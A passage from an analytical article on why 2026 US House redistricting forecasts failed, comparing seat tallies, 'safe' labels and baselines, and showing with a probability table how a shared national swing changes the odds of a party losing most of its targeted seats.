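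Trende's method also compares a real result, which includes luck, with a calculated one that doesn't. For example, a uniform swing implies that Beth Van Duyne of Texas would have lost her old seat. She won by nine points on the new map, and Trende thinks she would probably have won on the old one too. A better comparison would run the same model on both maps and keep each incumbent's personal strength where the voters stayed the same. It could then draw random errors for the rest and give a range for the difference in seats.

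### Which parts of the forecasts failed

The tallies of targeted seats failed badly as predictions. Republicans had won two of 14 by early December, although 15 had looked possible. The tallies' arithmetic was sound for a year like 2024, but most readers wanted to know about 2026, and the tallies didn't allow for a swing in the vote.

Labels such as "safe" had a similar problem. According to Rodden, The New York Times and Politico had used the 2024 presidential vote to credit Republicans with five more safe seats in Texas and three in Florida. When the national margin swung by nearly 16 points, many seats that had passed the outlets' ten-point test were no longer safe even for an ordinary candidate. Using a longer baseline, Rodden had counted 15 competitive districts in six states instead of five, a useful warning. But in five of those states (all but Missouri), Democrats won 24 seats that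 Republicans either held or had redrawn to win.

The swing contributed more to the forecasts' failure than the baselines did. In Texas, using either presidential election as the baseline gives roughly the right winners after an adjustment for the national vote. Without a swing, even a much better baseline would have missed most of the losses in North Carolina and Ohio.

Whether a forecast's range would have covered the result depends mainly on whether the forecast included a swing shared across districts. Suppose a party draws 11 seats, each with a baseline of 56.1%, as in Georgia's 12th District. The model gives the party an 83% chance of winning each seat, so the party would win about nine on average. The table shows the chance that it loses at least eight of the 11, as Republicans did in North Carolina.

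| Assumption | Chance of losing at least eight of 11 |
|---|---|
| Same chance in each district, but all independent | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared swing with a typical size of 0.117 | About 1 in 130 |
| Shared swing known to be 0.35 against the party | 57% |

North Carolina's districts weren't all alike, so these figures don't estimate what a forecaster should have predicted for the state. But a forecaster who treated the districts as independent would have ruled out the result.

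The evidence against the shared swing in Kenny and colleagues' model is weak. Their 95% range should miss about one election in 20, and 2026 was the 26th regular House election since 1976. The 2026 result would also barely change the model, because adding a swing of 0.23 to the 23 elections they used raises the typical swing from 0.117 to about 0.124.
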